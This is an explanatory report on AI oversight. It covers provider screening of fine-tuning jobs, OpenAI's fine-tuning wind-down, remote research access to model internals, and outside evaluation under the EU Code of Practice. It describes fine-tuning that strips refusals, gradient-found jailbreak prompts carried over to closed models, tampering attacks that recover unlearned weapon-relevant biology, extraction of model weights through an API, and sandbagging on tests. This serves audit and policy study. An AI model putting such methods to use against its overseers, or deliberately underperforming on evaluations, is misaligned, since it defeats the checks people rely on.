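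How well this first check works depends on the classifier. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran several moderation tools on their 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's public tool flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers, while OpenAI's actual screening of fine-tuning files flagged none of the examples. GPT-4, given the usage policies and a scoring guide, gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score. Better screening was therefore possible even then, though running a large model over every customer's file would have cost more. But data can pass screening and still weaken a model's safeguards.

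Screening also requires the provider to inspect files that may contain trade secrets or personal details. To limit the intrusion, Microsoft runs its checks in a private workspace for each customer and does not store training data for the checks. It records only whether the model can be deployed.

The second check comes after training and before deployment. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model and again pays nothing for the training. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have arranged different content filters elsewhere in Azure.

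OpenAI's guide describes a similar test with 13 categories, including advice on committing illegal acts, instructions for self-harm, threatening harassment, sexual content involving minors, and sensitive data. Each category has its own pass mark. If too many responses in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible. The guide also advises customers to run their own tests, since a general safety test won't show whether a model suits a particular use.

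Unlike reading the data, testing the finished model measures the thing that could cause harm. It could catch the accidental damage from a file like Alpaca, in which no single example looks dangerous. But it covers only the situations somebody thought to test. Neither company's documentation gives the numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how much worse than the original a fine-tuned model can be and still pass.

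At the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI said it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored usage for violations of its policies. Repeated testing is useful because OpenAI can add new tests after releasing a model to a customer.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes combining these separate checks. Its auditing agent is a language model that can investigate in several steps. It reads the training data, questions the model from before and after training, and judges whether the customer was trying to make the model harmful. Unlike a fixed list of test questions, the agent can use what it finds in the data to decide what to ask the altered model.

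### How many flagged jobs would be malicious

Even an accurate screen can produce mostly false alarms when malicious jobs are rare. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are malicious. Its screen catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then flag 90 malicious jobs and 999 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
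| Malicious jobs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent jobs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All jobs | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The screen stops 90 malicious jobs and misses 10. It also flags 999 legitimate ones, so only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged jobs are malicious. A provider that closed the account behind every flagged job would shut out about 11 legitimate customers for each malicious one.

The total is plausible. OpenAI reported in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models through its API between August 2023 and April 2024. The proportion of malicious jobs and the two error rates are invented.

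The provider's response to a flag matters as much as the screen's accuracy. Microsoft fails the job and gives the customer a chance to correct the data, so an innocent customer loses some time. Having a person review each flagged job would be fairer than closing accounts automatically, but at half an hour each, the 1,089 jobs would take one reviewer about 14 weeks.

The provider could add a second check, such as a test of the finished model. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first check and the two make mistakes independently. If the provider blocks a job only when both checks flag it, it blocks 81 malicious jobs and about 10 innocent ones, but misses 19 malicious jobs instead of 10. If it blocks a job when either check flags it, it misses only one malicious job but blocks about 1,988 innocent ones. The two checks would probably make mistakes on the same jobs more often than this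 assumes, so a second check would help less.

The better rule depends on how much harm a missed job could do. A provider might accept 19 misses to avoid bothering two thousand customers if the worst its model can do is write rude messages. But if the model could help somebody make a weapon, even one miss might be too many, and the provider might do better to vet customers before they can submit a job.

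### From GPT-3 to the wind-down

OpenAI has opened and retired several generations of fine-tuning. Customers first trained versions of GPT-3 models such as davinci and ada. In August 2023, OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo and announced that on 4 January 2024 it would shut down the older system and every model customers had trained on it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that those customers had to train new models on a newer base.

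Fine-tuning for GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini followed in 2024. Customers could later fine-tune the GPT-4.1 family on examples and o4-mini with reinforcement learning. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a participant complained that these had become the only choices. OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists no GPT-5 model.

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding the service down. It is doing so in stages, which OpenAI sets out in its list of shutdowns:

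| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never run fine-tuning can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations need to have used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days to create new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini stop working |
| 6 January 2027 | Active existing customers can no longer create new jobs |
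| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

The last two dates are close together because a fine-tuned model lasts only as long as its base. A customer who trained a version of GPT-4.1 mini on 5 January would have nine days to use it. OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. Its stated minimum notice for generally available models is six months, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, and OpenAI doesn't explain the shorter notice in the list. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity.

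OpenAI explained the wind-down in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that prompting had become cheaper and faster, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The law firm could now describe its house style in a prompt and attach a few sample contracts.

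OpenAI did not mention safety in its explanation for winding down fine-tuning, and nothing in that explanation suggests that screening had failed or that misuse had become common. The wind-down removes a way to strip refusals from OpenAI's hosted models, but only as a side effect. It would therefore be a mistake to count it as access withdrawn because a safety condition was no longer met.

The commercial explanation is plausible but hard to check. OpenAI gave no usage figures, and it had not added its newer models to the service. A developer in May 2026 had to choose between prompting a current model and fine-tuning one from the previous year. Some would have chosen prompting just to use the newer model, so falling demand may partly have resulted from OpenAI's own decisions.

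Customers offered other theories. One who posted part of the email in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether OpenAI was saving money, and said the decision weakened the main appeal of its services. A participant in the other thread thought OpenAI might be short of computing hardware. Neither offered evidence. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, argued that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users compared with the alternatives.

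Some customers cannot easily switch from fine-tuning to prompting. A company may have paid to prepare thousands of examples and built a product around the resulting behaviour. It can use the examples to train a model elsewhere, including one whose weights it has downloaded, but it cannot take the fine-tuned OpenAI model with it. OpenAI can therefore retire a harmless model that a customer still needs, using the same control that lets it stop a dangerous one.

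### What Anthropic and Google offer

Anthropic has opened fine-tuning much more narrowly. It announced a preview for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, and AWS made the service generally available in November 2024. In mid-2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Anthropic model in the list of models that can be fine-tuned in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could fine-tune it in only one AWS region. The list also included five of Amazon's Nova models and seven of Meta's Llama models.

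Bedrock customers also depend on how long the base model remains available. In what AWS calls a model's Legacy period, new customers can't adopt it, and AWS restricts further customisation. Customers who have already fine-tuned the model can keep using their existing versions and create new deployments of them. After the base model's end-of-life date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the provider.

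Google offers supervised fine-tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for machine learning. Its documentation covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite, among others. Google Cloud excludes tuning from its service-level agreements, the contracts that commit it to a standard of reliability, so a company whose tuning job stalls before a product launch has no claim under them.

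It is less clear which newer Gemini models customers can tune. In June 2026, StreamingMeme, a news aggregator, reported in *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* that Google's documentation listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 series as tunable. The Pro model it named was Gemini 2.5 Pro, not 3.5 Pro as the headline suggests. But in *Allowlist request*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer could see only the 2.5 models in the tuning menu and understood that Google was limiting 3.1 tuning to approved projects.

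If that customer was right, Google was vetting access to tuning on at least one newer model while leaving older ones open to everyone. The customer's request described the project, a real-time interview tool, and its purpose, much as developers once described their products to OpenAI. But the two accounts may come from different stages of the same release, since a company can add a model to its documentation before every customer can use it.

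| Service | Which of the company's models customers can tune | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own platform | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers only; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's models on Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | One region; further restrictions once the model enters its Legacy period |
| Google's models on Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 models; accounts differ on newer ones | No service-level agreement; possible approval for newer models |

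Google's customers face the same uncertainty about how long a tuned model will last. In *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, a developer running a live service on a tuned model wrote that Google had listed 17 October 2026 as the shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer asked whether the tuned version would stop on the same day and whether Google planned to offer tuning for any Gemini 3 model.

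## Remote study of model internals

Researchers who study a model's internals want to see how it produces its answers, and sometimes to change the process partway through. If the model is closed, they need its developer to let them do this without giving them a copy of the model. A public research service already provides this kind of access to open-weight models, but there is much less evidence that it works for closed ones.

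### What internals show that answers do not

Output probabilities make measurements faster and more precise. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about virology. With prompts alone, the evaluator has to ask the question repeatedly and count the right answers. If the true figure is 60%, 100 attempts give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. An evaluator who can see the probability of each option gets the figure from a single attempt. The advantage is greater for rare behaviour. If a model gives an answer once in 10,000 attempts, that answer probably won't appear in 1,000 samples, but an evaluator with access to the probabilities can still see how likely it is.

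Activations can show what information a model has picked up, even if the information never appears in an answer. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Using prompts alone, the auditor can compare many pairs of conversations and report finding no difference. With access to activations, the auditor can also train a probe to predict the user's politics from them. If the probe does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so has no basis for treating the two groups differently.

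A successful probe doesn't prove that a model uses the information the probe finds. A failed probe can also mislead if the model stores the information in a form too complicated for the probe to detect.

Researchers hope to detect deception in a similar way. A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones might flag when a model says something that its activations represent as false. But a probe that works on simple facts may fail when a model misleads a user about something more complicated, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect. The researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed agreed that mature versions of these methods would be especially valuable for safety testing, but disagreed about how achievable they were.

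### The case against relying on prompts

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can prove that a model has a fault by finding a prompt that triggers it, but can't prove that it has none, because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. Auditors therefore have to guess which prompts matter, and a developer that knows their guesses can train the model to pass those tests without fixing the underlying problem.

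Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a result. If the system refuses a request for a toxin recipe, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. The difference would matter if somebody stole the weights, because the thief would get the model without the filter. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because its explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

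Gradients let auditors search for faults by calculating, rather than guessing, which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an open-weight model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. Outsiders can therefore get some of the benefit without the developer's permission, but only if the prompts also work on the closed model.

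Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the system. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has already run can run different ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of black-box audits. It argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that it makes repeated questions easy to ask, shows how the system would behave in practice, and carries fewer risks for the developer. Bucknall and Trager likewise found in 2023 that prompting was enough for many of the evaluations researchers were then running.

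The two positions are compatible, because different claims need different evidence. An auditor needs only prompts to show that a chatbot gives men and women different advice about loans. To show that a model could not help anyone make a weapon, the auditor must rule out prompts that nobody has tried, and access to the model's internals helps much more with that than prompts do. Casper and colleagues therefore ask auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can judge how much weight to give an audit that finds no problems.

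Access also matters for investigating accidents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can check whether somebody poisoned the fine-tuning data, but a regulator that sees only the assistant's answers has to infer the cause from them, with less confidence.

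### Is dangerous knowledge absent or only suppressed?

A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge may lack the knowledge, or its training may have made the knowledge harder to reach. To find out which, evaluators can search for prompts that bring the knowledge back, or they can alter the model itself. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares these two methods and calls the second tampering.

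One study applied eight "unlearning" methods, which try to remove a chosen kind of knowledge while leaving the rest intact, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The target was biology that could help someone make a weapon. The study used 11 attacks on each of 65 models, made up of eight saved versions for each method and one public model. Five attacks changed only the input, and six changed the model's activations or weights.

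The table shows how the original model and the best version from each of four methods scored on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
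| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who tried only the input attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering brought most of it back. The four methods not shown reached between 64% and 67% after tampering. Tamper attack resistance held up best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often struggled to write fluently.

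The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues then tried an input attack that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had developed and kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, one step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The stronger attacks trained on text from biology papers, so the models may have learned some of the material during the attack. But one step on 64 short extracts is unlikely to teach a model that much biology, so most of the knowledge was probably already in the weights.

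The comparison may even overstate what input testing can do, since two of the five input attacks used gradients to find their prompts. An outsider with an ordinary account could not have run those two directly on a closed model.

Fine-tuning can also overstate the danger of a hosted model whose users can't retrain it. Che and colleagues treat the result as a cautious, deliberately high estimate of what some future prompt might achieve. When they predicted a model's worst result from the input attacks alone, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77. Adding tampering attacks raised it to 0.83, a useful but modest improvement. All these figures come from versions of one small model, and larger models may behave differently.

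### What detailed outputs reveal about a model's design

Developers have a good reason to be careful about what they show researchers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of several OpenAI models using only the company's public API. For less than $20, they extracted the entire final layer of two older models, ada and babbage, apart from a mathematical transformation they couldn't determine. This also revealed the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048.

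The researchers also found the exact widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that extracting the final layer would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, and chose not to do it. OpenAI had approved the research in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Some possible defences would remove detailed settings that researchers and developers also use to control what a model writes.

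Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the theft beyond one layer and no immediate practical use for the layer they had taken. They left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than simple imitation does. Their result matters more as a warning about researcher access than as a theft, because they obtained the layer through an interface that OpenAI had designed for ordinary customers.

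A researcher may be able to infer a model's weights from its activations, so withholding the weights is not enough to protect them. Casper and colleagues argue that sharing a small sample of weights is unlikely to be dangerous. They suggest a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and have the dispute adjudicated.

Evaluators can also learn dangerous information without copying anything. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone who tests a company's safety filters may discover how to get past them, and that someone who works for several companies may carry one company's secrets to another.

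There are several ways to let researchers study internals while the developer keeps control of the weights:

| Arrangement | What it protects | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher sends code and gets results back | The weights, if the service limits what it returns | Building the service and controlling what leaves it |
| Approved researchers get a special login | The weights, plus sensitive features that only vetted people can use | Vetting people and supporting old models |
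| Researchers work at the developer's offices | The weights, which stay on the developer's machines | Travel, supervision and a secure workspace |
| A secure enclave runs the test on hardware that hides each side's data from the other | The weights and the researcher's test | Special hardware and close coordination |
| The developer supplies a cryptographic proof of a result | The weights, without requiring special hardware | A great deal of computation |

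### Sending experiments to a hosted model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) shows how the first arrangement can work. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and NDIF's *The Fabric* advertises free remote access for research. According to Granted AI, a grants directory, NDIF has $9 million in funding from the US National Science Foundation.

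NDIF hosts open-weight models, which researchers could run themselves, but many can't afford to. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) compares the models studied in 184 interpretability papers by their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, even though much stronger open-weight models were available. Just loading a 530-billion-parameter model takes about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread across several machines.

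Suppose a researcher wants to know whether three particular neurons affect how Llama 3.1 completes the phrase "The truth is the". The researcher uses NNsight, NDIF's companion software, to write a few lines of code that set those neurons to a high value and save the model's output.

NNsight can run the experiment remotely instead of on the researcher's computer. It converts the code into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model's own calculations, and sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. The server inserts these operations as the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In this experiment, raising the three neurons' activations makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth", which is direct evidence that they influence the answer.

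Many researchers can share one copy of the model, because each graph changes only its own run. Anthropic had a system called Garçon for similar work, but it let researchers run any code, so each user needed a separate copy. At least one closed developer has therefore had tools for studying its models remotely, though it built them for its own staff.

Sharing saves time as well as money. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running experiments on a dedicated machine and found that NDIF was faster for models with three billion parameters or more. Sending an experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, regardless of model size.

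NDIF also requires researchers to have authorisation from a model's provider before they use the model. It enforces this through Hugging Face, the website from which researchers download a description of the model. A provider that requires people to accept a licence before downloading its weights can therefore apply the same requirement to remote experiments.

NDIF does not offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it would be technically feasible for companies to adopt their approach while keeping the weights secret. But NDIF has not had to show that it can stop a determined user from extracting weights, since its users can get them elsewhere. NDIF also lets researchers run almost any calculation and choose which results to save. A closed developer would need to restrict the calculations, the saved results or both, which would rule out some legitimate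 experiments.

One alternative is to give researchers full access to a mock model. They can write and test their code on it, then submit the code to run on the real model. Casper and colleagues call this a "flexible query API". The developer could check the code before running it, although that would take staff time, and some faults might appear only on the real model.

### Special logins and site visits

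A special login would let approved researchers work directly with features that ordinary customers don't have. Bucknall and Trager call this a research API and recommend that it offer output probabilities, flexible fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, and basic facts about how the developer trained each one.

They also want models to remain available after newer ones replace them. Otherwise, a group that finds a worrying behaviour may publish its results after the developer has retired the model, when nobody else can check them. Keeping old models running costs money, and the developer may have no reason to do it other than this research.

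This arrangement depends heavily on who approves the researchers. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, warn that whoever controls access has "de-facto veto power" over outside scrutiny. A company could turn down its harshest critics and cite security. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a government body or an independent third party could run the research API instead, with a formal process for vetting researchers.

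For the deepest access, researchers could work on the developer's computers at its offices. They could follow up unexpected results without waiting for approval of each request, while the developer made sure that no files left the building. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear safeguards, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. They also cite financial auditors, who sign confidentiality agreements and face legal penalties for misusing what they learn. These precedents come from other industries and are not evidence that any AI company has given outsiders this kind of access.

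### Enclaves and proofs

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. It is useful when the auditor has secrets as well. A government institute, for example, may have test questions about biological weapons that it doesn't want to share, and a developer that saw them could train its model to pass.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that works with enclaves, describes a "verifiable clean room" for such cases. The developer supplies its weights, the auditor supplies its test, and both agree on the program to run. The hardware issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program inside the enclave. Each side can check the attestation before releasing the key to its encrypted data. The program then runs, and both sides get proof of what ran.

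OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this in a small pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the pilot tested a model on CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset that AISI hosted, using enclaves on Nvidia H100 processors and OpenMined's software, PySyft. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, so the pilot put no valuable weights at risk and tested only whether the method could work.

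OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* also announces a test on a closed model. "Double-blind" means that neither side sees the other's confidential material. If the description is accurate, the test is an important step beyond the pilot, because the developer had a proprietary model to protect. But the claim to be first and the label "frontier-class" are OpenMined's own.

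If the program in the enclave only sends the model questions and scores the answers, a double-blind evaluation still gives the auditor only black-box access, though with better privacy. To study internals, the two sides could agree to run a program that reads activations, but they would again have to decide which results could leave the enclave. The enclave protects the inputs, but a careless choice of outputs could still reveal the model's design.

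Enclaves also require both sides to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Charnock and colleagues note that all the parties still have to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools generally need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

Funders and governments are trying to make the method more practical. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year grant of $10,943,400 from Open Philanthropy for OpenMined's work on testing frontier models. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of test data, and plans to use the results to help develop voluntary standards.

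Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For example, a developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its model's weights, then prove to an auditor that the model with that fingerprint scored 90% on a safety test, without revealing any of the weights.

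Such a proof only confirms a calculation chosen in advance, so it doesn't let a researcher explore a model's internals and follow up something odd. Producing one for a large model also takes far more computing power than running the model normally. Charnock and colleagues discuss these proofs as a promising tool for deeper access, not one that evaluators already use routinely.

### Who gets to study closed models

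Some outsiders get more access than ordinary customers. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI reported on voluntary work with the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart to test and strengthen their safeguards. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its specialists working closely with the companies to find weaknesses. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that an earlier AISI update highlighted "developer-provided deep system access".

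That phrase could cover several kinds of access. For example, AISI could test a model with its filters switched off, which is much deeper access than the public has, without seeing any activations or gradients. The collaborations therefore show that companies will open more of their systems to trusted government testers, but not that those testers can study the models' internals.

Most outside evaluators had less access. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that evaluators were often restricted to black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. This text can help an evaluator tell a refusal from a lack of ability, but it doesn't show the model's calculations directly because it is also model output.

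University researchers can't use NDIF to study the internals of the latest GPT or Claude models. They would need a separate agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the companies might not publicise every such agreement. Fine-tuning gave outsiders a partial alternative, because they could retrain an OpenAI model to see whether suppressed behaviour came back, but OpenAI is now closing that service.

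Casper and colleagues argue that deeper audits would benefit closed developers by making their safety claims more credible and helping them find the causes of faults. But they say companies have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. European rules are beginning to require access for some evaluators. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

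## Outside evaluators under the EU Code of Practice

The approval rules, data checks and restricted interfaces described so far limit what outsiders can do with a model. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models also have a duty to give some outsiders access. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires these developers to test their models for serious risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out how independent evaluators should take part in this testing and what access they should get.

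### Which models and companies the rules cover

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different kinds of task. The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on them.

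The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. 10,000 processors each doing 400 trillion operations a second would take about 29 days to do that many. Article 55 requires the developers of such models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

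The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them well behind the most advanced. They urged the Commission to update the threshold. Testing hundreds of models would take far more qualified evaluators.

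*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with systemic-risk models, so many of the signatures have little to do with outside evaluation.

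A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance another way. Signing reduces paperwork and gives a company more legal certainty, although following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. The detailed access terms therefore apply directly to OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed, but to Meta, which didn't, only as far as the Commission expects something equivalent.

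### Testing before release

The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Before a developer puts a model on the EU market, both its own staff and independent outside evaluators must test the model for these risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk they are testing for and adequate information security. They must agree to protect any confidential information they need to see.

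The developer must then provide:

- adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, chain of thought and raw output scores, and the version with the fewest safeguards
- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results
- enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, with at least 20 business days given as an example that suits most cases
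- enough computing power and engineering support to find problems, such as a software bug, that could make the model look less capable than it is

Evaluators are also supposed to try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as people who might misuse it would. If customers can fine-tune a model, a test that uses only prompts could miss abilities those customers would find. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum, which published a standard for outside evaluations, recommends fine-tuning access for evaluators in such cases.

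The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission. This helps to keep test questions secret.

Before release, the developer sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report describes the access and resources that each group of evaluators received, though the evaluators can send this information themselves instead. The AI Office can therefore tell whether a reassuring result came from a month's work with gradients or a few days of prompting. The public may know much less, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

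### When a developer can skip outside testing

The Code does not require outside testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any other reason to think it is riskier.

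This makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders tested a month earlier. But the developer makes the comparison itself, and quick benchmarks can miss knowledge that a little fine-tuning brings back, as the unlearning experiments on Llama showed. The reference can also be a model that went on the market before the Code's publication, even if no outsider tested it. That should matter less over time, because a new flagship model will usually be much more capable than anything from before July 2025.

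If the reference model later turns out to be unsuitable, the developer has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

A developer can also go without outside evaluators if it tries to appoint qualified ones and fails. It has to start looking early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and contact suitable evaluators promptly. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, but it can still release the model. A developer might therefore qualify for this exemption partly because its poor terms put evaluators off.

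### Access after release

Once a model is on the market, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it. The access must cover the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chain of thought of both. Signatories can provide it through an API, at their offices, on hardware they supply, or by publishing the weights. The exception for similarly safe models also applies to this requirement.

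These terms do not mention activations or gradients, unlike the terms for testing before release. They let the developer choose the evaluators but require it to publish its criteria for assessing applications. A critic whom the developer turns down can compare the decision with those criteria, but has no right of appeal under this part of the Code.

Once evaluators have access, the developer can't take legal or technical action against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or endangering the public. The developer can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

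### What counts as "appropriate" access

Whether evaluators see a model's internals before release depends on what the Code means by "appropriate". It defines the term as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best available. The state of the art goes beyond best practice, to the forefront of research, governance and technology.

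A standard based on what developers accept could stay low if they all gave evaluators little access. One of the Code's recitals, the introductory passages that guide its interpretation, makes this less likely. In it, signatories recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Prompting alone can rarely do that, so the recital is a good argument for deeper access to high-risk models. However, the Code does not specify which risks or tests call for which kind of access.

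### Three proposed access levels

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to make the requirement more concrete. They separated model access, information about the model and testing time, then combined the three into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompting, a helpful-only version, copies from different stages of training, the chain of thought, and the ability to switch filters on and off | Unfiltered fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, output probabilities, and the filters' responses | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own measure of error, and direct access to the filters |
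| Information | System prompt, topics included in and excluded from training, the company's statements about its own tests, and the design and performance of its filters | Detailed methods behind the company's tests, and settings for tools and sampling | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds, and safety training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
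| Suitable for | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, especially when the release decision depends on the results |
| Proposed match with the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative methods |

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. At AL1, the evaluator can question a version that doesn't refuse requests, and can read its reasoning. At AL2, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model to see whether suppressed knowledge comes back. AL3 adds access to the model's activations, which might show that the model is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on the test).

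Access to activations is an important difference between the upper two levels. Charnock and colleagues count limited access to activations as grey-box access and describe AL2 as grey-box, but they don't include activations in their list for AL2. An evaluator with AL2 access might therefore be unable to train a probe.

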